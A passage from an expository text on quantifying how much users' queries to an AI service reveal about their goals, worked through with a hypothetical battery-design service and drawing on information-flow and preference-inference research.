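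Merging observations can also cause trouble. Saeidian and colleagues construct a case with four equally likely secrets and four outputs. Two of the outputs leak 2 bits each but together appear only 10% of the time, and the other two leak 0.15 bits each. A designer could promise that the leakage stays within 0.15 bits at least 90% of the time. If someone then sorts the outputs into two groups, each with one rare and one common output, and records only the group, both groups leak 0.26 bits. The promise now fails every time, even though the sorting discarded information. Saeidian and colleagues propose calculating the promise in advance for the worst possible sorting. For the battery service, a promise about full queries may therefore not hold for a log that keeps only their categories.

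### Choosing a grain

No formula picks the grain, but an analyst can ask what each split is for.

A split is easiest to justify when the separated goals produce different queries. If survey drones and delivery drones produce the same queries equally often, merging them loses no Shannon leakage and shortens the list. In practice, the analyst can only estimate these frequencies. With 300 projects of each kind and one query per project, chance alone can easily make two shares that are both truly 80% appear 6 points apart, so a smaller difference in the log isn't enough to justify a split. The decision to split or merge also holds only for the current set of queries. If the service starts letting customers specify how a battery copes with repeated take-offs, the two kinds of drone may no longer produce the same queries.

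Queries alone are a poor guide to which differences between goals matter, though. A drone that carries blood and one that carries explosives may need exactly the same light battery. An analyst should keep two goals apart if it would harm somebody for an observer to tell them apart, even when the queries are identical. The calculation may then give zero leakage for that split, a useful result that a merged list could not show. The harm can be hard to foresee. Alvim and colleagues point out that a person's favourite dish may be harmless information today but not after medical researchers link it to a disease. They use this to argue for considering every possible reward, as maximal leakage does. An analyst who wants a more informative figure than the worst case can at least use worth assignments to put the judgement about harm in writing.

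Splitting a goal also requires an observer who could use the finer distinction. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) describes observers who benefit from guessing a value close to the secret, a part of it, or some property of it. If an AI system offers drone batteries only in steps of ten minutes' flight, it doesn't need to know a customer's desired flight time to the nearest second to choose a battery. What an observer can use also depends on how hard the inference is. In their paper on worth, Alvim and colleagues note that a public encryption key completely determines the matching private key, but that the two shouldn't be treated as equally sensitive because computing the private key from the public one would take far too long. A more capable system might make inferences that a current one can't, so a log that the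 service keeps for ten years needs a finer list of goals than one it deletes every night.

When these considerations conflict, the finer list is usually the better starting point. The analyst can divide the total Shannon leakage exactly by level, into 0.30 bits about the size of the battery and 0.28 bits about the product within each size. Min-entropy leakage doesn't divide this way, so the analyst has to calculate it separately at each level and give the chances of a correct guess before and after. The analyst should also fix the list before calculating anything, since a few splits can turn 1 bit into 0.014 bits.

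## Choosing the prior over goals

After fixing its list of goals, the battery service still has to decide how probable each goal is before any query arrives. Most of the calculations so far gave each of the four goals a probability of 25%. The probabilities could instead come from counts of what people have asked for, from how simple each goal is to describe, or from the observer's beliefs. Depending on this prior, the min-entropy leakage in the battery example can be anything from 0 to 1.26 bits, even if the same customers ask the same questions.

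### Equal probabilities

Equal probabilities depend on how the analyst divides up the goals, so they are not a neutral way to express ignorance. The probability of a goal can change even when the analyst has learned nothing new about the customers. With four goals, the medical implant gets 25%. If the analyst instead lists only "inside the body" and "outside the body", the implant gets 50%, and if the analyst splits the drone goal into five kinds of drone, the implant gets 12.5%.

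Raising the prior probability that a project is an implant from 25% to 50% also increases one query's min-entropy leakage from 0.22 to 0.77 bits. A request for long life at 37 °C then raises the probability of an implant to 89% instead of 73%.

Equal probabilities do have one good use, which is to give an upper bound on min-entropy leakage. For any given channel, no prior produces more, as Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022) point out in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*. The 1.26 bits for the four battery goals is therefore the maximum for that list. Equal probabilities don't always maximize other measures, though. If nobody built cars and the customers were evenly split among the other three goals, Shannon leakage would rise from 0.59 to 0.72 bits. An observer can also guess the goal correctly more often when the goals are unequally likely, even though it learns less from the query.

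### Counting what people ask for

Several AI companies now publish figures on what people use their systems for, which look like a ready-made prior. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. A language model sorted the messages into 24 categories, which the researchers grouped into seven topics. The table gives the shares of the five largest topics and combines the other two.

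| Topic | Mid-2024 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help | 12% | 5% |
| Multimedia | 2% | 7% |
| Everything else | 7% | 11% |
| Entropy of the shares (bits) | 2.19 | 2.34 |

The study also reports that tutoring makes up 36% of practical guidance and how-to advice another 30%. In two thirds of writing requests, users ask ChatGPT to change text they supplied. Technical help consists of programming, calculation and a little data analysis. Splitting the mid-2025 topics in these proportions gives eleven groups instead of six and raises the entropy to about 3.08 bits.

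The entropy changed little over the year, even though the topic shares shifted a lot. Writing lost a third of its share and stopped being the most common topic. An observer still using the 2024 figures in mid-2025 would guess "writing" and expect to be right 36% of the time, but would be right only 24% of the time.

A bigger problem for anyone interested in human goals is that when the labels describe a user's intention, it is usually the immediate one. Chatterji and colleagues say that their categories often apply to the user's intention, and that "we never directly observe the ground truth". In one of their examples, a runner might ask for the qualifying times of the Boston Marathon, which counts as seeking information, or for a training plan, which counts as practical guidance, though both requests could come from the same wish to run the race. Different goals can also get the same label.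 "Rewrite this HR complaint", another of their examples, is presumably a writing request whether the person wants an apology, a transfer or a colleague's dismissal. Requests for a drone battery and an implant battery might well get the same label too, so the battery service can't work out from the published shares how common implants are.

Chatterji and colleagues also classify messages by the kind of response the person wants. In 49% of messages the person asks for information or advice, in 40% they ask ChatGPT to do something, and in 11% they only express a view or a feeling. The entropy of this distribution is 1.38 bits, and its categories reveal even less about the person's ultimate goal.

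In their study of Microsoft's workplace assistant, M365 Copilot, Counts, Chen and colleagues (*AI in the Enterprise*, 2026) use the phrase "user goal" for a work activity, such as editing documents, from a US government list of 332. The average conversation contained 1.68 of these goals, so the researchers divided each conversation equally among its goals. The resulting shares add up to 100%, but they don't describe a secret with one value per conversation. Each share is the probability of picking that activity by first choosing a conversation at random and then choosing one of its activities at random.

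The same study shows that a usage prior depends on whose usage is measured and when. Programming accounts for 20% of prompts from people in software and IT, but 2% from people in marketing. Between June and September 2025, requests for information fell from 38% to 33% of prompts. Usage is also a poor guide to what people do in general. Physical activities such as moving objects make up 23% of the work done in the labour market, but Counts and colleagues found almost no use of Copilot for them.

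For the battery service, its own log is therefore a much better source than somebody else's. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) has figures up to September 2026, but they leave out enterprise accounts and the company's coding agent, and according to the page, business and technical uses are probably underrepresented. Most people who commission batteries are business customers. Even one person may need two priors, one for work and one for outside it, because people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something or carry out a task at work as outside it, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

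Researchers could try to design better labels. Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran (2025), in *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions*, criticize existing schemes as too general, too tied to one domain, or too focused on narrow functions of dialogue. Their own scheme, based on 1,193 conversations, has three levels and covers social interaction as well as practical tasks. But it classifies what users do in a conversation, and conversation logs often don't show why they do it. The battery service would have to ask its customers to learn their reasons.

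Even a good survey can miss rare goals. *What Work is AI Actually Doing?* (2025) reports usage for individual work tasks, a much finer list than the ones above. The largest task accounts for 4.8% of AI conversations and the median task for 0.006%. A goal as rare as the median task would probably not appear among the battery service's 2,400 projects. The analyst shouldn't give it a prior of zero, because an observer who follows Bayes' rule could then never infer that goal, whatever the evidence.

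A common fix is to add one imaginary case to every goal's count. This hardly changes the prior when there are four goals and 2,400 projects, but with 10,000 goals the imaginary cases would outnumber the real ones by four to one, and the prior would again be close to equal probabilities.

### Simple goals first

Another approach gives higher probability to goals with shorter descriptions. In the usual version, each extra binary digit in the shortest description of a goal halves its probability:

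p(x) is proportional to 2^(−length of the shortest description of x)

This is useful when goals are sentences. There are infinitely many possible sentences, so they can't all have the same probability, but a suitable code can give each one a probability above zero while keeping the total at 1.

But the lengths depend on the language. Suppose an energy company's catalogue uses the code 0 for grid storage, 10 for cars, 110 for drones and 111 for implants. The priors are then the same as in the shattering example, where one query leaked 0.32 bits of min-entropy. A hospital supplier's catalogue might instead use 0 for implants, 10 for grid storage, 110 for cars and 111 for drones. The implant's prior is then 0.5 and the leakage is 0.49 bits.

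Mathematicians have a partial answer to this. If both languages can describe any computer program, a fixed-length translator can convert descriptions from one to the other, so the two lengths never differ by more than a constant. The constant hardly matters for long descriptions, but a translator of only 10 binary digits still allows a goal's unscaled weight to differ by a factor of 1,024, which is more than enough to reverse the order of four battery customers.

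There is also no strong reason to expect simple goals to be common. Many people want grid storage because cities need electricity at night, and they would still want it if the phrase for it were very long. A simplicity prior seems most useful for dividing a small amount of probability among goals that nobody in the survey mentioned.

### A rare goal in the battery example

Suppose the survey finds that 70% of projects are grid storage, 20% are cars, 9% are drones and 1% are implants. The channel is the same as before. Multiplying each entry by its prior and taking the largest product in each column gives

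V(X) = 0.70

V(X | Y) = 0.56 + 0.10 + 0.07 = 0.73

The min-entropy leakage is log₂(0.73 / 0.70), or 0.06 bits, compared with 1.26 bits for equal priors. Shannon leakage falls from 0.59 to 0.24 bits. An analyst could accurately report that the queries now reveal very little, even though an observer who always guessed "grid storage" would be right 70% of the time without reading any of them.

The system can leak far more than its average of 0.06 bits about a customer who needs an implant battery. A request for long life at 37 °C raises the probability of that goal from 1% to 0.008 / 0.107, or 7.5%, which is a gain of 2.9 bits.

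The table compares the three queries. The "best guess" column compares the chance of a correct guess after each query with the 70% chance before it. The last column gives the pointwise maximal leakage and, in brackets, the goal whose probability rises by the largest factor.

| Query | Share of queries | Best guess afterwards | Change in best guess (bits) | Pointwise maximal leakage (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
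| "Cheapest per kWh" | 64.9% | Grid storage, 86% | +0.30 | 0.30 (grid storage) |
| "Lightest per kWh" | 24.4% | Car, 41% | −0.77 | 1.71 (drone) |
| "Longest life at 37 °C" | 10.7% | Grid storage, 65% | −0.10 | 2.90 (implant) |

After a request for long life at 37 °C, "grid storage" is still the best guess, but slightly less likely than before. This query therefore leaks −0.10 bits when leakage is measured by the best guess, but more than either of the other two queries when it is measured by the goal whose probability rises most.

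Pointwise maximal leakage can't be negative, because some goal must become at least as probable as it was before the query. The queries' factors, weighted by how often each query occurs, average 2.4. The base-2 logarithm of 2.4 is 1.26 bits, which is this channel's maximal leakage under any of these priors.

Saeidian and colleagues give an example of differences that average doesn't show. A secret has three equally likely values, and two systems each have a maximal leakage of 1 bit. In one system, every output leaks 1 bit. In the other, one output in six reveals the secret completely, leaking 1.58 bits, and the most common output leaks 1 bit. They argue that a designer should look at the whole distribution of leakage and decide whether rare, revealing outputs are acceptable. For the battery service, a promise of "at most 1.71 bits" would hold for 89% of queries but fail for the query that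 implant customers send most often.

Still, 2.9 bits is easy to overinterpret, because only 7.5% of the people who send the 37 °C query are building implants. An observer who has to make one guess should ignore that possibility, but it is worth pursuing for an observer who can cheaply follow up every such chance, say by showing an advertisement for surgical supplies.

### What the observer believes

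All these figures assume that the observer knows the true shares. In *Belief in Information Flow*, Clarkson, Myers and Schneider argue that there is generally no reason to assume this, because an attacker's probabilities are beliefs and may be wrong. They define information flow as how much more accurate the attacker's belief becomes. For a fixed true answer, this is the same gain used to measure learning about human body temperature.

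In their example, a password must be A, B or C. The attacker is 98% sure of A and gives the others 1% each. The real password is C. The attacker tries A, the program rejects it, and the attacker now gives B and C 50% each. The attacker's uncertainty has risen from 0.16 bits to 1, so a measure based on uncertainty gives a negative leak. But the probability the attacker gives to C has risen from 1% to 50%, a flow of 5.64 bits. This is more than the 1.58 bits needed to specify one of three passwords because the flow also had to correct the attacker's confident mistake.

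The opposite can also happen. Clarkson and colleagues describe a program that reports a secret yes-or-no value and gets it wrong 1% of the time. An attacker with no initial opinion who sees a wrong report becomes 99% sure of the wrong value. The attacker's uncertainty falls by 0.92 bits, but the flow is −5.64 bits, and Clarkson and colleagues call this negative flow misinformation.

A milder case would occur in the battery service whenever an implant customer asks for the lightest battery. With the skewed priors, this query lowers the observer's probability of an implant from 1% to 0.82%, because only 20% of implant customers send it, compared with 24.4% of all customers. The flow is log₂ (0.0082 / 0.01), or about −0.29 bits. If the same customer then asks for long life at 37 °C, and each query depends only on the goal, the second request adds 2.92 bits. Clarkson and colleagues prove that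 such flows add up exactly, so the total is 2.63 bits, and the observer's probability of an implant rises to 6.2%.

Averaging the flow over the queries that each kind of customer sends shows who is most exposed.

| True goal | Share of projects | Average flow from one query (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Grid storage | 70% | 0.10 |
| Car | 20% | 0.23 |
| Drone | 9% | 1.09 |
| Medical implant | 1% | 2.26 |

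These add up to the Shannon leakage of 0.24 bits when weighted by the shares. Nearly all of the service's implant customers could be unhappy about their exposure and that number would not visibly change.

A belief of exactly zero breaks the measure, because the formula then divides by zero. Clarkson and colleagues avoid this by admitting only beliefs that give each value at least a fixed fraction of an equal share. With four goals, an equal share is 25%, so a 1% belief in implants is 4% of it. But the equal share depends on how many goals are listed, so changing that number can change which beliefs are admissible.

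### When the observer's prior is wrong

If the observer's beliefs match the true shares, the average flow equals Shannon leakage, which is a poor guide to the danger from a single guess. Hamadou, Sassone and Palamidessi (2010), in *Reconciling Belief and Vulnerability in Information Flow*, therefore combine beliefs with the chance of a correct guess. Their *belief-vulnerability* is the true probability that the observer guesses correctly by choosing the value it believes most probable, breaking ties at random.

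Suppose a materials designer trained only on crystals knows how customers ask for batteries but assumes the four goals are equally common. The true shares are still 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%.

| Observer's prior | Correct before the query | Correct after the query | Leakage (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true shares | 70% | 73% | 0.06 |
| Equal probabilities | 25% | 64% | 1.36 |

The misinformed system gains far more bits from the query than the informed one, and more than the 1.26 bits possible with a correct prior. Yet it is right less often than the informed system, and it would be more accurate if it ignored the queries and always guessed "grid storage".

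Hamadou and colleagues make the same point with a number from 0 to 3. An informant tells the observer whether the number is odd or even, and a program then reveals whether it is in the lower or upper half. The program raises the observer's chance of guessing the number from 49% to 98% if the informant is right 98% of the time, but only from 1% to 2% if the informant is wrong 98% of the time. The leakage is 1 bit in both cases. They conclude that the threat remaining after the observation matters more than the amount leaked, which seems right for human goals as well.

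Misleading the observer can therefore protect a secret, but how well depends on what the observer sees next. Another program in the paper puts 0 and 3 in groups of their own and leaves only 1 and 2 together. Its output reveals 0 and 3 whatever the informant said, so the observer is right at least half the time. A stream of battery queries would have a similar effect. A system that assumes equal shares expects 32.5% of customers to ask for the cheapest battery, but 65% do. The system will soon detect the difference, so builders should not expect it to stay ignorant of the market.

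### One prior or a range

An analyst might report the lowest and highest leakage over many priors instead of picking one. A range makes it harder to get a reassuring result by choosing a convenient prior, and it shows readers how much of the figure comes from the data.

A range over every possible prior is nearly useless. The bottom is always zero, because an observer who is already certain has nothing to learn. The top of the min-entropy range is the value for equal priors. So the battery service would report "between 0 and 1.26 bits" whether it had surveyed all its customers or none. To get a narrower range, somebody has to decide which priors are reasonable, and that person can manipulate the decision too.

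A single prior from a good survey gives a definite answer that others can check against next month's customers. This approach suits cases where outside data exist, and Saeidian and colleagues give the example of location services, which can take their priors from population density maps. No such map exists for human goals, and a survey from one year may be out of date the next.

The main figure should probably use one prior based on counts, varied only within the range the evidence supports. For example, if monthly surveys put grid storage at 60% to 80% of projects, its prior probability would vary over that range, and the other goals would keep their relative sizes.

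| Share of grid storage | Min-entropy leakage (bits) | Shannon leakage (bits) | Gain on the implant from a 37 °C query (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.17 | 0.27 | 2.87 |
| 70% | 0.06 | 0.24 | 2.90 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.18 | 2.93 |

The gain on the implant hardly changes, because it depends on the prior only through the overall frequency of the 37 °C query, which stays between 10% and 11%. The probability that a 37 °C query comes from an implant customer is less stable. If the survey found 24 implants among 2,400 projects, sampling error alone would allow a true share of roughly 0.6% to 1.4%, and that probability could be anywhere from about 5% to 10%. A service worried about those customers can therefore state the gain with some confidence even when it can't say very precisely how many of them it has.

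## Modelling how people turn goals into queries

In the battery example, 80% of the customers who want grid storage ask for the cheapest battery. This figure is made up, and the service has no program it could read to find the real percentage.

A password checker's code determines the whole channel. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) analyses a checker for a random 64-bit password. For any guess, the code accepts exactly one value of the secret, so one attempt leaks only about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits. If the passwords' probabilities made acceptance and rejection equally likely, the same code would leak 1 bit. Anyone with the code and the prior can repeat both calculations.

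In the battery service, the channel is human behaviour, which may change from year to year. The channel may also depend on the observer, whereas a password checker runs the same code no matter who is watching. People word requests for whoever will read them, so a customer who thinks the system covers some medicine might ask for a pacemaker battery, while one who thinks it covers only crystals might give a temperature and a lifetime.

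### The noisy-rational model

Researchers who infer goals from behaviour usually assume that people are only noisily rational. For queries, the formula is

P(q | g) = exp(β · u(g, q)) / the sum, over every query r, of exp(β · u(g, r))

Here g is the goal, q is the query, and u(g, q) is how much that query is worth to someone with that goal. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the given power. As in the robot-arm study, β sets how reliably people choose the queries worth most to them, from random choice at zero to perfect choice at infinity. Dividing by the sum makes each row of the channel add up to 1. The model is also called *Boltzmann-rational*.

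Suppose there are three equally likely goals. Each has its own best query, worth 1, and the other two queries are worth 0. A customer sends the best query with probability exp(β) / (exp(β) + 2), and the observer guesses the goal that matches the query.

| β | Chance of sending the best query | Min-entropy leakage (bits) | Shannon leakage (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 58% | 0.79 | 0.18 |
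| 3 | 91% | 1.45 | 1.06 |
| Towards infinity | Towards 100% | Towards 1.58 | Towards 1.58 |

Every row uses the same goals, queries and prior, so changing β alone takes the leakage from zero to its maximum.

A value of β means little without the scale of the worths, because doubling every worth and halving β leaves the channel unchanged. Its meaning also depends on what it was fitted to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used β = 1.0 in their word-guessing algorithm because it made the algorithm's guesses most like those of their participants. That value is therefore a setting for how observers reason and was not measured from how people stack blocks.

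The worths are harder to find than β. *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering* (Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke, 2025) uses a model of questions from *Relevant answers to polar questions* (Hawkins, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2025). In this model, a person asks a question to make a decision, such as what to order in a café. The question's worth is the value of the choice the person expects to make after hearing the answer, minus a penalty for asking. The answerer then uses Bayes' rule to infer the decision from the question.

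The test used 30 short scenes. In one, a customer asks for iced tea in a café that has only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay. Across the scenes, 52% of people's answers offered just the closest substitute, such as the iced coffee, and none offered just the unrelated item, such as the Chardonnay. Several versions of the model predicted these proportions fairly well. But a leakage analysis needs the probabilities of the questions, not the answers. In one version, a language model that was not told any goal judged how likely somebody was to ask the question, and the predictions were only slightly different. Good predictions of answers are therefore weak evidence for a particular channel from goals to questions.

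An analyst can't confirm the formula from a log of queries either, because setting u(g, q) to (ln C(g, q))/β makes the formula reproduce any channel without zeros exactly. The formula is testable only if the worths come from another source, such as a survey of how well each battery would serve each product.

### Near-duplicate queries

The noisy-rational formula treats every query as a separate option, which distorts the results when several queries mean the same thing. In the case with three goals and β = 3, suppose customers can word the third goal's best query in ten ways, each worth 1 for the third goal and 0 for the others. A customer with the first goal now sends that goal's best query only 65% of the time instead of 91%, because each of the ten wordings is a separate small chance of a mistake. The min-entropy leakage falls from 1.45 to 1.19 bits, even though only the analyst's list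 of phrases has changed.

*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people behave this way. Participants saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and chose a route to a goal. With one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. Another group saw the same grid with two extra routes on the right, both similar to the one already there. The noisy-rational formula predicted that only 23% of this group would go left, but 41% did. The group had only 37 people, so the 41% is a rough estimate, but it still differs significantly from 23%.

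The model by Bobu and colleagues divides the weight of each option by a measure of how many similar options surround it. Ten identical wordings then share the weight of one, and the leakage in the example returns to 1.45 bits. They also found that an observer who uses the ordinary formula infers too little from a choice with many similar alternatives and too much from an unusual one.

A battery analyst could get much the same correction by grouping queries by meaning before applying the formula. But wording can also carry information. If professional engineers write "gravimetric energy density" and hobbyists write "lightest", merging the two phrases hides a difference that is available to the AI system. The analyst could instead model two choices, first what to ask for and then how to word it, both dependent on the goal.

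### Mistakes that reveal goals

In the table for β, people who choose better leak more because each goal has a different best query. When goals share a best query, people who choose better can leak less. Consider two equally common kinds of drone builder who both prefer the lightest battery to the cheapest. For racing drones the lightest is worth 3 more, and for toy drones only 0.5 more. If the builders always chose the best query, they would all ask for the lightest, and the observer would learn nothing about which kind they were. At β = 1, builders of racing drones ask for the lightest 95% of the time and builders of toy drones 62% of the time, so one query leaks 0.41 bits. At β = 0 the leakage is also zero.

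Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, proved an extreme version of this. They constructed cases with two possible actions in which perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing about a person's reward function, while noisy-rational behaviour identifies it exactly, however many reward functions are possible. They measure the Shannon leakage from the whole *policy*, which includes the exact probability of each action. One choice between two actions can't leak more than 1 bit, so an observer would need a long record of the same person's choices to approach that leakage.

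They also simulated drivers who had to merge into traffic. Each driver had one of four possible reward functions, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever they wanted, and their driving leaked about 0.01 bits. Drivers who planned three steps ahead leaked 1.00 bits, because those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake. In the battery service, a careful procurement department might likewise reveal less than a hurried engineer who asks for whatever matters most that day.

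### Planners and rewards

These calculations all assume a known planner, the rule that turns a goal into behaviour. In practice the analyst sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the planner and the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate the two.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a pair (p, R). R is the person's reward function, and p is a planner, which takes any reward function and returns a policy. A pair fits the person if p(R) = π, where π is the person's policy. To make the problem as easy as possible, they assume the observer knows all of π, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so more data can't help.

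Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. The planner that returns π for every reward function proves this. So any reward function is consistent with anything a person does. Any planner that can produce π is also consistent with that policy, given a suitable reward function.

This ambiguity is worse than the one discussed earlier, in which equivalent reward functions lead to the same behaviour under a known planner. Here the candidates include a reward function and its exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that a system ignorant of the true reward function can't avoid the risk of serious loss, because whatever it does, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible.

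Most of the pairs allowed by the theorem are absurd, and scientists usually dismiss absurd explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails because some of the absurd pairs are very simple, and they give three examples.

| Pair | Planner | Reward function | Account of a customer who asks for the lightest battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | Returns π whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Asks from habit and wants nothing |
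| (p_g, R_π) | Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action in π, 0 for any other | Wants only to send this query |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action in π, 0 for any other | Hates sending this query and always does the most hated thing |

They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. The argument then goes as follows.

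1. Any pair that fits the person also generates the policy, because applying the planner to the reward function gives π. This takes little extra code, so no such pair can be much simpler than π.
2. A few extra lines of code turn π into any of the three absurd pairs.
3. The absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits can be.

The argument needs a programming language in which these operations are short, since a strange enough language can make any chosen pair the shortest.

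Simplicity also can't determine the sign of the reward. If (p, R) fits, so does (−p, −R), where −p negates the reward function and then plans as p would. The noisy-rational formula has the same symmetry, because negating β and every worth leaves β · u(g, q) unchanged. Converting one pair into the other takes very little code, and the correct pair isn't guaranteed to be the shorter one.

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also requires the sensible account of a person to be more complex than the absurd ones. They argue for this but don't prove it. A sensible account must include many details about biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. An account of the buyers has to state the size of each effect and classify it as a mistake, and people from different cultures disagree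 about which effects are mistakes.

This is the weakest step, because human behaviour is complicated too, and a complicated account of planning and reward could still be the shortest way to generate it. Physicists similarly use complicated laws because a list of every event would be longer. Armstrong and Mindermann would have to answer that physicists can test laws by their predictions, whereas all the pairs of planning and reward that fit a person predict the same behaviour. Neither Theorem 1 nor the problem of the sign depends on this dispute.

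Other kinds of simplicity don't seem to help much. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves absurd pairs near the top. Penalising only complex planners favours the greedy one, and penalising only complex rewards favours the reward of zero. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not a mixture that uses habit in some situations and greed in others.

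### The consequence for leakage

Armstrong and Mindermann do not discuss leakage, so what follows is an inference from their theorem. Two accounts can fit the same people and differ completely in how much their behaviour leaks. In the first, the planner ignores the reward function, so every row of the channel is the same and behaviour leaks nothing about the reward under any measure or prior. In the second, the planner is greedy and each person's reward is to act as they do, so behaviour discloses the reward completely.

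A hypothetical log of 1,000 battery queries contains 325 for the cheapest, 400 for the lightest and 275 for the longest life at 37 °C. The battery example produces these shares with equal priors.

| Account of the customers | Min-entropy leakage (bits) | Shannon leakage (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Their queries come from habits unrelated to their goals | 0 | 0 |
| They follow the channel in the battery example | 1.26 | 0.59 |
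| Each wants only to send the query that they send | 1.32 | 1.57 |

Counting the queries can't provide evidence for one row over another. Linking queries from the same customer doesn't help, because a lasting habit can produce the same patterns as a lasting goal.

The last row shows full disclosure, but an observer who learns that a customer wants to send a certain query has learned nothing beyond the query, and still doesn't know whether anybody is building a drone. The zero in the first row is more dangerous, since a service that wanted to report low leakage could claim that its customers ask from habit, and nobody could disprove the claim from its log.

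### Assumptions about human rationality

Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy is to add *normative assumptions*, which state what counts as roughly rational behaviour or which rewards are likely. They point out that people often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational. Since behaviour alone can't justify these judgements, people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation.

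We can exclude the three absurd pairs by assuming that people's goals affect their queries and that people prefer queries that serve those goals. But these assumptions don't determine how strong that effect is. Suppose half the customers with each goal follow the battery channel and the other half ask from habit, in the same overall proportions. The log looks the same as before, but the min-entropy leakage is 0.77 bits instead of 1.26.

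Stronger assumptions narrow the range but may be false. Chan and colleagues found that an observer who treats short-sighted people as noisy-rational can do worse than one who ignores their behaviour and keeps the prior. In one example, a person goes to a nearby reward because they don't plan far enough ahead to notice a more distant one. The observer wrongly concludes that the distant reward can't be worth much more. An observer who assumed the right type of irrationality often did better than one who assumed noisy rationality, even when they got the degree of irrationality wrong.

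*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the broader criticism that noise can't explain all the ways people fall short of the best action, and that a utility function can't capture everything that motivates them, because people also act for reasons. An engineer might ask for a cobalt-free battery because she thinks buying cobalt is wrong. An analyst could give that query a high worth, but the number wouldn't include her reason.

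One could also look at how a person decides, not only at what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and believe, from the cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. Her reward function in one case is the exact opposite of the other, yet she calls in both. If Alice were a program, her code might show which explanation is right, provided its variables mean what their names suggest. The battery service can't inspect its customers' reasoning this way, so it has to state its assumptions about them and recalculate the leakage under several different sets of assumptions.

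### Asking people for their purposes

The service could also ask customers what their projects are for and compare the answers with their queries. The analyst could then use counted frequencies instead of modelling the unknown planner. Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2019) study the same method in *F-BLEAU* for computer systems whose workings the analyst can't inspect. The simplest estimate of each entry C(x, y) is the share of examples with secret x that produced observation y.

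Counting works for three fixed queries but fails for free text, where almost every query is new. Cherubin and colleagues therefore also use a *nearest-neighbour* rule, which guesses that a new observation has the same secret as the most similar earlier one. In one test with 100 secrets and 10,000 possible outputs, counting needed 35,016 examples to give a stable estimate, while the nearest-neighbour rule needed 333. With another noise setting, both needed about 153,000. No method is best for every system, so they recommend trying several and using whichever gives a stable estimate from the fewest examples.

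The battery service could train such a rule on 2,000 of its projects and test it on the other 400. If the four goals are equally common and the rule guesses the goal correctly for 54% of the test projects, the min-entropy leakage is at least log₂(0.54 / 0.25), or 1.11 bits, apart from sampling error. It could be higher, because a better guesser might find patterns that the rule missed.

The survey has to stay separate from the queries, since stating a purpose can reveal what the question alone does not. *Quantifying Epistemic Relevance* describes an experiment by the psychologist Herbert Clark, who had people call liquor stores and ask whether a fifth of Jim Beam cost more than $5. Employees were more likely to state the price if the caller had first mentioned wanting to buy some bourbon, and more likely to answer just yes or no if the caller had mentioned having $5 to spend. If customers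 get used to stating their purposes in the survey and start adding them to their queries, the survey will increase the leakage it was meant to measure.

Surveys also reintroduce the assumption that people know their goals and report them honestly. Chan and colleagues used simulated people partly because an experimenter who asks real people for their reward functions has to trust the answers, and may never find out if they are wrong.

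Errors in customers' survey answers can lower or raise the measured leakage. If 10% of customers tick one of the four purposes at random, the measured min-entropy leakage falls from 1.26 to 1.18 bits. But if customers forget why they asked and infer a purpose from their old query, the survey will overstate how much the queries revealed. Even so, a survey seems the best of the remedies for a secret such as the product, which customers can easily name and the service can sometimes check against a delivery address. It is much less convincing for customers' deeper motives.

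### Future behaviour as the secret

An analyst can avoid the split between planner and reward by defining the secret as something people will do, such as which battery a customer eventually buys or what query they enter next. The service can observe that action without deciding what the customer wanted.

In the battery example, suppose one project sends two queries, each depending only on the goal. Before seeing either query, an observer's best guess for the second is "lightest", which is right 40% of the time. After seeing the first, the best guess is that the customer will repeat it, which is right 60.5% of the time. The first query therefore leaks 0.60 bits of min-entropy about the second, or 0.24 bits by Shannon's measure. The service could calculate both figures by counting pairs of queries in its log, and they would be the same whether customers chose their queries to serve a goal or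 out of habit.

The drawback is that people's behaviour doesn't always match their goals. A customer who wanted an implant battery but ran out of money will buy nothing, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that failing to achieve a goal doesn't show that somebody wanted to fail. We also learn little from the next query about why the customer is asking at all.

Another problem arises if the AI system can influence the behaviour it predicts. If it recommends a certain battery, it can more easily predict that the customer will buy that battery. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a manipulative advertisement that leads people to buy a product, from which the system infers that they like it. To measure what the queries reveal, the service should choose behaviour that the system can't affect, or have the system record its predictions before it replies and then withhold its recommendations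 from some customers.

### Whether the ambiguity protects people

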